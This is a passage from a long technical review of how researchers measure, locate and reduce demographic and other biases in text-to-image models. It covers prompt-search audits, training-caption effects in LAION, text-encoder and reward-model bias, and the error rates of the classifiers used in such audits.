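The least biased of all 103 models was Inkpunk, an art model. A strong visual style hardly affects a score based on objects. The 2025 study also removed common colour words from BLIP's captions because they had skewed the results. That may have been sensible, but a model could make every train yellow without affecting its score. A single number is convenient for ranking models, but an auditor looking for associations has to check the lists.

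### Which patterns matter?

Those lists get long quickly. A thousand concepts form 499,500 possible pairs, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take almost 1,400 hours. Most pairs never occur, and a minimum support removes many others, but thousands could easily remain. Most will be things like plates on tables and shoes on feet. Others will be false alarms that arise only because the search makes so many comparisons.

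Better statistics can help with the order of the list. One option is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln(lift) / −ln(support)

NPMI runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated concepts, and gives less weight to very rare pairs. In the street example, the basket scores 0.51 and the accordion 0.33, so the basket moves to the top. But *Stranger Things* (2026) warns that NPMI measures how regularly things appear together, not whether the combination is plausible. It also can't measure harm, since a fork with a plate could have the same score as a wheelchair with a disabled person.

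*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a way to get a much shorter list. The method searches CLIP's vocabulary for words that, when added to the prompt, most improve the average match between the text and all the generated images. If every picture of a kitchen included a clock, adding "clock" should raise the match. The method produces a short phrase for each prompt without an object detector or access to the model's internals. But it assumes that the hidden concept appears in most of the images, as a deliberately planted one does. A weaker association, such as the one between jogging and women, might be harder to recover.

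Other tools leave the decision to a person and are designed to make it quicker. Abdel Magid and colleagues built one that runs in a Jupyter notebook, a common environment for data analysis. Users can sort concepts by frequency or stability, filter them by keyword, and click on one to see the relevant parts of the images and the prompts that produced them. An auditor could click on "stick", for example, and find that it refers to a branch.

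*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) presents ViBEx, a tool that lets users devise their own tests for bias. The user starts with two groups of images, such as 50 of women and 50 of men, and types in any property. Within about two seconds, CLIP estimates which group matches the property better. The user can also work in reverse by generating five images of, say, a happy person and checking which group they resemble.

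The images stay visible throughout, so users can spot CLIP errors that a table of scores would hide. In one case, the image that CLIP matched best with "black person" was a dark silhouette, and none of the images showed anyone with dark skin.

Three experts used ViBEx to look for gender differences in Stable Diffusion 3 and listed 20 candidates. Eschner and colleagues then generated 50 new images for each candidate and labelled the faces with a separate classifier. All four candidates the experts had found by working in reverse passed this check. For example, the model mostly generated men for "person" and "happy", and women for "beautiful" and "dark skin". But most of the properties that had seemed typical of women in the original images failed the check, because the new images showed mainly men.

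Eschner and colleagues attribute this to the model's general tendency to draw men. The original result can still be correct, since the two tests measure different things. Suppose a property appears in 30% of a model's images of women and 10% of its images of men. ViBEx compares equal numbers of both, so it links the property to women. But if the model draws men 80% of the time when the prompt doesn't state a gender, the ratio of women to men among people with the property is 0.2 × 30% to 0.8 × 10%, or 6 to 8, so only 43% are women. An auditor therefore has to say whether a finding means that women are more likely to have the property, or that people with the property are more likely to be women.

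The experts also noticed things that an automated method missed. Eschner and colleagues gave the same starting prompts to the first stage of TIBET, in which GPT-3.5 proposes possible biases. Its proposals covered only half of what the experts had found in two comparisons, one of gender and one between Germany and Nigeria. They included broad categories like age and occupation but not "happy" or "bright colours", probably because GPT-3.5 had no access to the images. Eschner and colleagues suggest using software to test large numbers of generic biases while people look for the more specific ones.

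## Which biases do natural captions miss?

Testing a model on a list of captions shows how it handles common wordings, but can easily miss rare ones. If a phrase appears in one caption in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 captions has about a 90% chance of missing it. Even a much larger sample might include it only a few times, and OpenBias drops any bias with fewer than 30 captions. Some researchers therefore search for prompts that produce skewed images instead of relying on sampled captions.

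### Breeding prompts

*MineTheGap* uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and alters them. A language model (Llama 3.1) writes 15 short prompts, the text-to-image model generates 15 images from each, and the program scores every prompt for bias. It selects the five most biased prompts and asks the language model for two mutations of each, so "a doctor" might become "a nurse" and "a surgeon". Five new random prompts bring the total back to 15, and the process repeats.

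This search needs a score that works for any subject, from doctors to butterflies. The language model therefore writes 15 variations of each prompt that fill in details the prompt leaves open, such as a female doctor or a doctor in a busy emergency room. CLIP measures how well every variation matches every image, and the program calculates

score = ½ · (Q{max_j S_ij} + Q{max_i S_ij}) / mean(S)

S_ij is the similarity between variation i and image j. The program finds the best-matching image for each variation and the best-matching variation for each image. Q takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values in each case, so one or two unusual matches don't determine the score. The first term is low if several variations have no matching image, and the second is low if several images match none of the variations. Dividing by the average similarity makes scores comparable across prompts. A lower score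 means more bias.

For "A photo of a doctor", FLUX.1 Schnell drew no women, and the program listed the female doctor among the missing variations. The other three models each drew at least one woman, so the program didn't list the female doctor for them. One good match is enough to cover a variation, which is a serious limitation. A model that draws 14 men and one woman could do about as well on gender as one that draws eight men and seven women. The program also always lists four missing variations, however varied the images are.

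The reference here is the set of plausible readings that Llama generates for a prompt, and some of these contradict the prompt. Llama's variations on "A landmark in daylight" included a futuristic cityscape in artificial light, so an image model could get a worse score for following the prompt and showing only daylight.

### Checking the score

*MineTheGap* validated the score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 portraits of 40 occupations, with variations that combined genders and races. It compared the resulting ranking of occupations with how heavily one gender dominates each occupation in US labour statistics. It reports a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.68 for the method from *Stable Bias* and 0.64 for OpenBias.

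The lead over *Stable Bias* is too small to mean much with 40 occupations. Recalculating the correlation from the published rankings gives about 0.69, which nearly closes the gap. The result also depends on CLIP, since two other image-text models gave 0.63 and 0.62. The variations covered only gender and race, so this targeted test is weak evidence about how the score handles landmarks or butterflies.

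Women make up 84% of US social workers, yet the score ranked social workers as the least biased of the 40 occupations. The workforce figures don't show whether Stable Diffusion drew a good mix of people or the score missed a skew.

A user study supports this more directly. People saw 40 pairs of prompts with their images. Each pair had one prompt from the search and one random prompt, and people chose the less biased of the two. Most people chose the searched prompt in only four pairs.

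Many of the prompts the search found are about nature, with words like "field" and "forest", and the missing variations most often involve the setting. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass. The researchers could also direct the search towards gender, race and age by changing Llama's instructions. The search then found a prompt for which the same model drew only male scientists.

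*MineTheGap* also found low scores for some ordinary COCO captions that OpenBias had not flagged. For "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", OpenBias's questions covered the person's gender, age and activity, but a VQA model could not judge gender or age from the images. The variations instead pointed to missing locations. For a caption about someone in purple and black striped socks, OpenBias's question was about the colour of the socks, while the images showed little except socks. In these cases the caption list contained a suitable prompt, but OpenBias missed the bias because its questions did not cover it.

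### How guidance strength changes the result

*MineTheGap* also generated images from 45 random prompts at several guidance strengths, using the same seeds at each strength. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion, stronger guidance led to scores indicating more bias. This fits the known loss of variety under stronger guidance, but it doesn't show in which direction a particular attribute will shift.

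Kim and colleagues compared the lowest and highest guidance strengths in FLUX.2 for 25 occupations and four prompt templates. Stronger guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96% of the cases where men are the majority, but in only 40% of those where women are.

Kim and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the model's prediction without a prompt, which leans towards women. Guidance pushes images away from that prediction, so it can move them towards men even when the prompt alone produces mostly women. Suppose a model draws 63% women without a prompt and 55% women for some occupation at a guidance scale of w = 1. Under the idealised formula for guidance, the share of women falls to 31% at w = 4. When Kim and colleagues shifted the unprompted prediction towards men, the asymmetry shrank.

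The number of denoising steps also affects bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, using from 6 to 250 steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising after image quality had levelled off. In small models trained on deliberately biased data, weak guidance with few steps could produce less bias than the training data contained, while strong guidance produced more. A search at one combination of settings may therefore find prompts whose images are much less skewed at another.

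### Steering a language model towards a skew

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, search for prompts that favour a chosen group, such as men. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, is therefore open about the wording but not about the attribute. A language model receives instructions not to mention gender and continues an opening such as "A photo of a person working as a". At each step, the program considers 100 possible continuations and keeps the ten with the highest values of

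score = log P(prompt) + λ · log(average P(male))

P(prompt) is the probability the language model assigns to the wording, and including it discourages gibberish. The program estimates P(male) by partly denoising images from ten starting points and applying a simple classifier to the h-space activations. The number λ sets the weight of the skew relative to natural wording.

The researchers ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on a version that others had fine-tuned to reduce bias. They removed prompts that revealed a gender, generated ten new images from each remaining prompt, and labelled them with a separate classifier. The table shows the average percentage of men.

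| Source of the prompts | Original model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard occupation prompts | 53 | 49 |
| Language model without a search | 69 | 59 |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85 | 73 |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search (λ = 100) | 91 | 76 |

The debiased model looks balanced on standard prompts, but 76% of its images show men when the prompts come from the search. That figure is an average over the 78 of 100 prompts that passed the gender check. The search can therefore find a set of apparently neutral prompts that produce mostly images of men, but the 76% isn't an estimate of what the model's users would get.

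The comparison with the standard prompts also exaggerates how much the search contributed. The language model alone raised the share of men from 49% to 59%, presumably because it picked different occupations and details. Telling it to favour men raised the share to 73%. The search's figure was 76%, and the two figures have overlapping margins of about 5 points each. A search for prompts that favour women produced 42% women on the debiased model, less than the 51% from standard prompts.

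An average of 49% also does not show that the model was balanced for each occupation, because male and female skews can cancel out. Kim and colleagues tested the same debiasing method at the same guidance strength and found that occupations were still 13.7 points from an equal split on average. When they varied the guidance strength, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women within an occupation averaged 19.3 points. Some of the bias was therefore visible without unusual prompts.

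The clearest evidence comes from experiments on the original model in which every prompt named the same occupation. When the language model alone wrote prompts about doctors, 67% of the images showed men. The search found wordings that raised this to 82%, and others that produced 78% women. Words about thinking and technology tended to go with men, and words about gardens, crafts and emotions with women. An audit that used only "a photo of a doctor" would miss the effect of these other words.

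The search does less well on newer models. With FLUX, telling the language model to favour men produced 81% men, while the search reached at most 68%. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 79% and 71%. These models take so much computation to run that Plitsis and colleagues had to test each continuation from only one starting point, which probably weakened the search.

Some of the prompts are also unlike anything a person would type, such as one that describes an engineer with "transpherist specs". GPT-5 rated the language model's ordinary prompts 3.76 for plausibility and the searched prompts 2.60. The gender check also missed a published example that describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

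### Debiasing without a list

Developers can also train models on the prompts from a search. Plitsis and colleagues trained the debiased model further on such prompts and ran the search again. The share of men was 47%, compared with 71% after further training on standard prompts. Part of this difference was a general shift away from men, since the share also fell from 57% to 45% on prompts that the language model wrote without a search.

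This approach still needs someone to choose gender as the attribute. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) presents a method meant to avoid that choice. For each prompt, the method generates 2,000 images and trains a small network to predict CLIP's representation of the finished image from the h-space activations. It then groups similar images and steers new batches towards a more even spread across the groups.

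The translation step matters because the raw activations didn't separate even by gender. When Korada and colleagues divided the activations for "A face of a person" into two groups, the groups didn't match CLIP's labels of men and women. After translation, gender separated well, but race and age remained mixed together. The raw activations' failure to separate by gender is a reason for caution about any clusters in raw h-space, although the food maps came from a different setup.

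Balancing the groups can correct a skew that nobody has named, but it also treats equal shares as ideal, whatever the groups contain. It can't add anything that never appears in the 2,000 images. It also has to be repeated for each new prompt, so it can't correct a skew under a rare wording until someone tries that wording.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, avoid the training for each prompt, and their method lets the user set any target share. It needs no labelled images, but the user has to describe the attribute in words, such as a person with or without eyeglasses. That makes it easier to correct a bias that an audit has found, but it doesn't help to find one.

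### Another model as the reference

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compares the images two models generate from the same prompts. GPT-4o lists features that appear more often in one model's images, and CLIP checks the list. A language model then describes the prompts that trigger each feature and writes new prompts to test that description. After several rounds, the method produces a feature and a description of the prompts that trigger it, such as "flames" and "strong emotions".

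The CompCon method found that PixArt tended to add wet streets to images for prompts about loneliness or sadness in a city, while SDXL-Lightning did not. An audit using COCO captions would probably miss this, because they seldom mention loneliness. CompCon also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 associated media professions with African American people.

To measure CompCon's accuracy, Dunlap and colleagues created 60 artificial differences by adding a feature to half of the prompts. On a scale where 1 is a full match and 0.5 a partial one, CompCon's best guess at the feature scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.47 for an earlier method. Its findings are therefore useful leads, but they still need to be checked by counting how often the feature appears. Because CompCon uses a second model as the reference, it also misses any bias that the two models share, such as both drawing only male engineers.

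### A search result is not a rate

A successful search shows that a bias can occur. To estimate how often it occurs, researchers need a random sample of the prompts they care about. The percentage from a search can't provide that estimate, because the search selects prompts that give skewed results.

Suppose a rare wording appears in 1 of every 100,000 prompts and produces 95% men, while a common wording appears in 1 of every 50 and produces 60% men. Compared with an even split, a million images would include four or five extra men from the rare wording and 2,000 from the common one. A search would rank the rare wording first, although the common one affects far more images.

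Choosing the most extreme result also exaggerates chance differences. If a search tests 375 prompts with 15 images each, and every prompt is equally likely to produce a man or a woman, there is about a 75% chance that at least one prompt will show 13 or more men. Plitsis and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new images for the final count, but their percentages still describe only the selected prompts.

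If a wording is absent from a random sample of 1,000 captions, a researcher can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 0.3% of the source, but can't tell how the model would respond to it. A search that finds no bias doesn't prove that there is none either, because the search may exclude wordings that trigger it. For example, the instructions in *MineTheGap* told Llama to avoid words like "beautiful", but Plitsis and colleagues found that describing an artist as "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women.

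The two approaches work best together. A researcher could take a wording found by a search, measure its effect with new seeds, and count how often it appears in a collection of real prompts such as DiffusionDB. Multiplying the effect by the frequency would estimate how many images the bias changes, at least for people whose prompts are in the collection.

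## Do the associations come from the training captions?

An audit can show that a model regularly adds something to its images, but not where the model learned to do so. The first place to look is the training data. Seshadri and colleagues looked there for the source of associations between gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, while the LAION training captions were still public.

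The researchers chose 62 occupations and four short prompts describing the face of someone with that job, a portrait of them, them smiling, and them at work. They generated 500 images for each combination of occupation and prompt. For each occupation, they also sampled 500 LAION captions that mention it and collected the matching images. CLIP labelled the gender of the person in every picture. The researchers discarded pictures where CLIP's confidence was below 90%, or where a face detector didn't find exactly one face.

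They then calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The result is positive if the generated images are further from an equal split. Women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. (This leaves out occupations that lean towards men in one set of images and towards women in the other.)

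This is puzzling because a model is trained to match its data, not exaggerate it. But the prompts never state a gender, and many of the captions do. Among training images of engineers whose captions don't state a gender, only 10% show women. Using that figure as T gives an amplification of 40 − 40 = 0.

### Captions mention what is unusual

People are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The table applies those rates to 1,000 invented images of mechanics.

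| Images | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Caption states gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Caption doesn't state gender | 64 | 560 | 10% |

A model that perfectly learns the images whose captions don't mention gender would draw women 10% of the time for the prompt "a mechanic", although women make up 20% of the mechanics in its training data. This is because captions are more likely to mention a mechanic's gender when she is a woman. Captions of nurses are more likely to point out the men, so the model would draw male nurses less often than they appear in the data.

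Captions and prompts also differ in what they describe. Some LAION captions that mention a president are about the president of Planned Parenthood or a basketball team's president of operations, but Stable Diffusion mostly drew heads of state, often American ones. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompts. They measured similarity with a separate language model so that any bias in Stable Diffusion's text encoder wouldn't affect the choice.

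| Training captions in the comparison | Amplification, SD 1.4 | Amplification, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 disappears. The remaining 4.35 points vary between prompts, from 1.11 for the face prompt, which could be chance, to 8.72 for the portrait prompt. The wording also changes how often women appear in the images. They appeared in 9.4% of the portraits of attorneys but in 65.1% of the pictures of attorneys at work.

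The researchers then removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts, with ten images for each. Amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is low partly because the model almost always follows a stated gender, so the figure for captions without gender words, 2.05 points, is more informative. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, which suggests that the model wasn't simply reproducing memorised images.

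Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the gender split in training images whose captions resemble the prompt. Amplification is smaller when measured against those images, but the generated images haven't changed, and someone who types "an engineer" still gets 10% women.

An audit based on captions can make a model look less skewed than short user prompts would. Removing captions with gender words doesn't fully solve this, because other captions still hint at gender, such as one that describes a "muscular bearded athlete".

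Something similar could happen with trains. If people mention a train's colour mainly when it is unusual, the images whose captions omit it would show a narrower range of colours than real trains have. A researcher could check this by labelling the colours of trains in LAION's images and comparing images whose captions mention the colour with those whose captions don't, but the studies of training data discussed here concentrate on people.

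### How well do counts in LAION predict the images?

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers far more than 62 occupations by labelling the people in an earlier and smaller LAION collection. An object detector found 277 million people. The researchers discarded those who were too small to judge, which left about 200 million people in 108 million images. A classifier then labelled each person's apparent gender and race. In a check of 648 images, it never labelled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when human annotators chose "unclear".

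The researchers took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share of women. They compared this with the share of women in up to 100 images that Stable Diffusion generated for the same word. They also measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men.

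A straight line fitted to the results had an R² of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP, the R² in the main results ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs the researchers used to represent men and women. They summarise this by saying that simple counts in the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

R² can be high even when a model strongly amplifies the skews in its training data. It measures how well differences between words in the training data predict differences between words in the model, not how large the model's skews are. Suppose three jobs have 45%, 40% and 30% women in the training images, and 40%, 30% and 10% in the model's images. The model has doubled each job's distance from an equal split, but R² is exactly 1.

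The match with LAION doesn't establish that its captions caused the associations. The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion was trained on other web data, which probably contains many of the same stereotypes, so some of the match could come from the encoder. Girrbach and colleagues also had to assume that LAION-400M resembles the parts of LAION-5B that Stable Diffusion was trained on, which seems reasonable for common words.

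Labelling errors and the small number of generated images per word could account for some of the unexplained 30–40%. So could indirect association, where a word rarely appears with women itself but often appears with other words that do. Allowing the line to curve raised R² by only one to three points. Restricting the counts to captions without gender words might help more, given what Seshadri and colleagues found.

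For race, the comparison between data and models was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. In the data itself, however, among images whose captions include one of 63 words related to crime, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the dataset overall, and the share labelled Black was about 1.5 times as high. Two human annotators often disagreed about race, so the exact figures are uncertain. The figures also don't show whether an image generator repeats these associations.

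### Bias from the text encoder

Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate the contribution of the text encoder, CLIP, because its training data isn't public. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) addresses the problem with a proof and then a small experiment.

The proof starts from the fact that the denoising network sees only the encoder's numbers, not the words. If the numbers for "nurse" are nearly the same as those for "female nurse", and small changes in the numbers cause only small changes in the network's predictions, the two prompts must produce similar images:

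difference between the two sets of images ≤ √T · L · distance between the two encodings

T is the length of the denoising process, and L is the network's maximum sensitivity to changes in the encoding. The difference is the largest gap between the two prompts' probabilities of producing any given kind of image. If the right-hand side is 0.05 and every image for "female nurse" shows a woman, at least 95% of the images for "nurse" must show a woman too. Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the proof guarantees little unless the encodings are extremely close, so it shows how an encoder could cause bias but not how often this happens.

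Across 146 professions, gender bias in CLIP's encodings was mildly correlated with gender bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. But Stable Diffusion had also learned from skewed images. To separate the effect of the encodings from that of the training images, the researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among the nurses, the philosophers and the people with no stated occupation. They replaced CLIP with an older set of word encodings that has well-documented gender biases.

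| Prompt | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Women in training images | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.441 | 0.255 | 50% | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.547 | 0.534 | 50% | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.176 | 0.290 | 50% | 44.6% |

All three results go in the direction the encodings predict, and an unequal number of men and women in training can't explain them. But the evidence is weak. After discarding unclear pictures, the researchers had only 109 nurses and 130 philosophers, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points for each. On its own, the result for philosophers could be due to chance. The 15-point gap between nurses and philosophers is more convincing, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28 points. The experiment used a single model with tiny images, so it can't show how much CLIP contributes to the skew in Stable Diffusion.

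### What does the diffusion stage add?

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, tried to measure the bias from the diffusion stage separately in DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. They used 28 prompts, including an engineer, a gymnast and a person using a hair drier, with 20 images for each. They used CLIP to compute two scores for every prompt. The text score measures how much closer the prompt's words are to male words than to female ones, and the image score makes the same comparison with pictures. They defined diffusion bias as the difference between the two scores' absolute values.

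In both models, diffusion bias averaged 0.05 for things people traditionally associate with women and 0.01 for those they associate with men. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the diffusion stage itself contributes to bias, especially for things associated with women. This is weak evidence, because CLIP's similarities between two pictures may not be on the same scale as its similarities between two pieces of text. The measure also gives the same value whether the diffusion stage strengthens a bias or weakens it. Most importantly, the diffusion stage learned from captioned images, so even a perfect measure of what it adds would include the effect of the training data.

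The second measure divides bias in comparisons between images and text by bias in the text alone. For gymnasts it reaches 26 in both models, probably because the text score is close to zero. If the text score were 0.001, an average image-text score of only 0.026 would produce this ratio. The summary also gives the wrong average for the male-associated prompts in Stable Diffusion 2. The published average is 3.15, which is higher than the largest individual value of 2.87. Recalculating it from the individual values gives about 1.7.

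Experiments with invented associations are easier to interpret. Roos and colleagues trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In one dataset, 90% of the images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit, such as red for zero. Nobody outside the experiment associates zero with red, and the models had no pretrained text encoder, so they can only have learned the link from the training images.

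The fresh noise that some samplers add during denoising also affected how biased the images were, as did guidance strength and the number of steps. Adding noise mattered mainly when the noise level was between about 5 and 40, on a scale from 0 to 80. Roos and colleagues suggest that the model determines the biased feature in this middle range.

The same model can amplify associations in its training data at some settings and not at others, so researchers have to decide which settings to judge it by. Roos and colleagues argue that results from a very large number of steps come closest to what the model learned. That is a sensible convention for research, but people who use an image generator see the results of the settings its developer chose.

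### Reward models

Many developers continue training a model after it has learned from captioned images. They often use a reward model, which scores an image for its quality or its match to the prompt, and adjust the image model to get higher scores. Developers can also use reward models to pick the best of several images or to filter training data, so the scores can affect the images at more than one stage.

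CLIP often serves as a reward model. Kuchlous and colleagues had it score the same pictures of medical professionals once for "doctor" and once for "nurse". On average, pictures of men scored 0.02 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". The researchers calculated that a model that draws only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than one that draws a balanced mix, so a developer who chose between the two by this score would choose the more stereotyped one.

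Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, compared several reward models using sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. For occupation prompts, pictures of men tended to score higher when most US workers in that job are men, and pictures of women tended to score higher when most are women. But pictures of men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs where most workers are women, and the reverse didn't happen.

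The researchers then tested how images change when they are optimised for a reward model's score. They used three models that generate an image in one step, and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score without changing the image models themselves. Optimising for PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts described ordinary activities, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. The sexualised images that an earlier audit found in Pick-a-Pic are a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't trace the effect to them.

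Another test started with images of people from different racial groups and used prompts that didn't mention race. The table shows how often people not initially labelled White were labelled White after the adjustment.

| Reward model | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People initially labelled White nearly always stayed White. These percentages may exaggerate the effect of the reward models. To get the starting images, the researchers had to search for unusual noise that produced, say, a Black doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". Almost any change to such noise might move the image back towards the model's usual output. But when they adjusted the noise to lower the score instead of raising it, more people kept their original label, so the reward models seem to cause at least part of the shift.

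The experiment shows which way the scores push an image, but not how far the same scores would move a model during training. Fine-tuning changes the model for every prompt and usually limits how far it drifts. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare a model before and after fine-tuning with each reward model.

### Changing the data and training again

The best way to show that the captions cause an association is to change them, retrain the model, and see whether the association changes. Two models could be trained with the same images, architecture and settings, one on the original captions and the other on copies with every gender word deleted. None of the captions for female engineers would then state a gender. If the uneven use of gender words explains the skew, the share of women in images generated for "an engineer" should rise from about 10% towards 25%. If it stayed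 near 10%, the text encoder or something else in training would be a more likely cause.

None of the studies above ran this test on a large text-to-image model, but several changed the data in other ways. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) trained a diffusion model on face photographs balanced by gender, race and age. The model still generated a higher share of men than its training data contained. It used no captions, so neither captions nor a text encoder can explain the result, though errors in labelling the generated faces might. Balanced training data may therefore not be enough to produce balanced images.

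Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, rebalanced the data used to train CLIP. This tended to make CLIP better at classifying images but could make it worse at finding the right image or caption. With a newer architecture and better-filtered data, both abilities improved slightly. This is encouraging for developers who want a less biased text encoder, but it doesn't show how using one in an image generator would affect the images.

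OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL·E 2. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the filters could remove more images of women than of men. The company checked for this by counting words in the captions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. Giving more weight to the remaining images of women reduced both changes to about 1%.

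Those figures describe the training data, not the images that DALL·E 2 generated. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less strict and reports that this reduced the model's bias against generating women. This is close to a controlled test of the filters' effect, but DALL·E 3 also had new machine-written captions and other changes, so an outsider can't tell how much the filters contributed.

Researchers could now run a cleaner test with open data, such as the 100 million captioned images in GPIC. Its captions are machine-written and may lack people's habit of mentioning the unusual, which would let researchers add that habit to one copy of the captions and not the other. The altered copy would state the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. If models trained on the two copies then differed in how often they draw female mechanics, any difference beyond the usual variation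 between training runs would come from the captions.

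## How reliable are the measurements?

Most percentages in these audits come from a model that labels images, so its mistakes become part of the result. Let t be the true share of women in a set of images, a the share of women whom the classifier labels as men, and b the share of men whom it labels as women. Then

measured share of women = t × (1 − a) + (1 − t) × b

Zeng and colleagues found that CLIP labelled gender correctly in 96% of the 1,800 images they checked by hand. Suppose it mislabels 4% of women and 4% of men, and only 2% of the images show women. CLIP would then label 5.8% of the images as showing women (0.02 × 96% + 0.98 × 4%), almost three times the true share, and two thirds of those images would show men.

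Equal error rates make a skewed model look more balanced. In this example, the OpenBias severity score, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means a single class, would fall from 0.86 to 0.68. Generating more images wouldn't help, because the measured share would still settle at 5.8%.

If a classifier misidentifies one gender more often than the other, it can make balanced images look skewed. Suppose half of the firefighters in a model's images are women, and the classifier mistakes 20% of the women for men because of their helmets but classifies all the men correctly. The measured share of women would be 40%.

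An average error rate may also be wrong for a particular occupation. CLIP found no women among SDXL's pilots or construction workers. If Zeng and colleagues generated 60 images of each, as they seem to have done for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 4% error rate would have given CLIP a more than 99% chance of mislabeling at least one of the 120 images as a woman. CLIP probably makes fewer mistakes on these images than on the rest, so applying the average error rate to them would overcorrect.

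### How accurate are the classifiers?

Accuracy also depends on the test images. *BiasIG* compared several models on 1,000 generated images that covered a range of races, sexes and ages. Ten trained annotators labeled the images. The table shows the percentage of each model's labels that were correct.

| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
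| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 61.5 |
| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL after fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

CLIP's 87.2% accuracy in classifying sex is well below the 96% that Zeng and colleagues found. At that error rate, a true share of 2% women would be measured as about 14%. The vision-language models classified sex much more accurately than CLIP but made many mistakes on race and age until the researchers fine-tuned InternVL on FairFace, a large collection of labelled face photographs. An auditor measuring only sex can therefore use a general vision-language model with some confidence, but race and age require a specialised one.

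*OpenBias* (D'Incà et al.) compared its VQA model, LLaVA 1.5, with a classifier trained on FairFace. On SDXL images, the two agreed on gender in 92.8% of cases, age in 72.3% and race in 55.9%. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because the FairFace classifier makes mistakes too. *BiasIG* avoids classifiers of this type because they can confuse the main person in an image with people in the background. This could easily happen in images generated from COCO captions about streets and beaches.

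Two classifiers can disagree about individual images and still produce similar shares for each group if their mistakes cancel out. D'Incà and colleagues compared the shares using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical. For gender in SDXL's images from COCO captions, it was 0.002, roughly the difference between a 50–50 split and a 53–47 split. For race it was 0.184, roughly the difference between 50–50 and 78–22. On COCO's real photographs, the figure for race was 0.028. So the classifiers' agreement about race in photographs doesn't carry over to generated images, and OpenBias's race results for SDXL depend heavily on which classifier is right.

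### Newer vision-language models as judges

Recent audits use stronger models. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each generated portrait to one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Two members of the team labelled 300 of the images themselves. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

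kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

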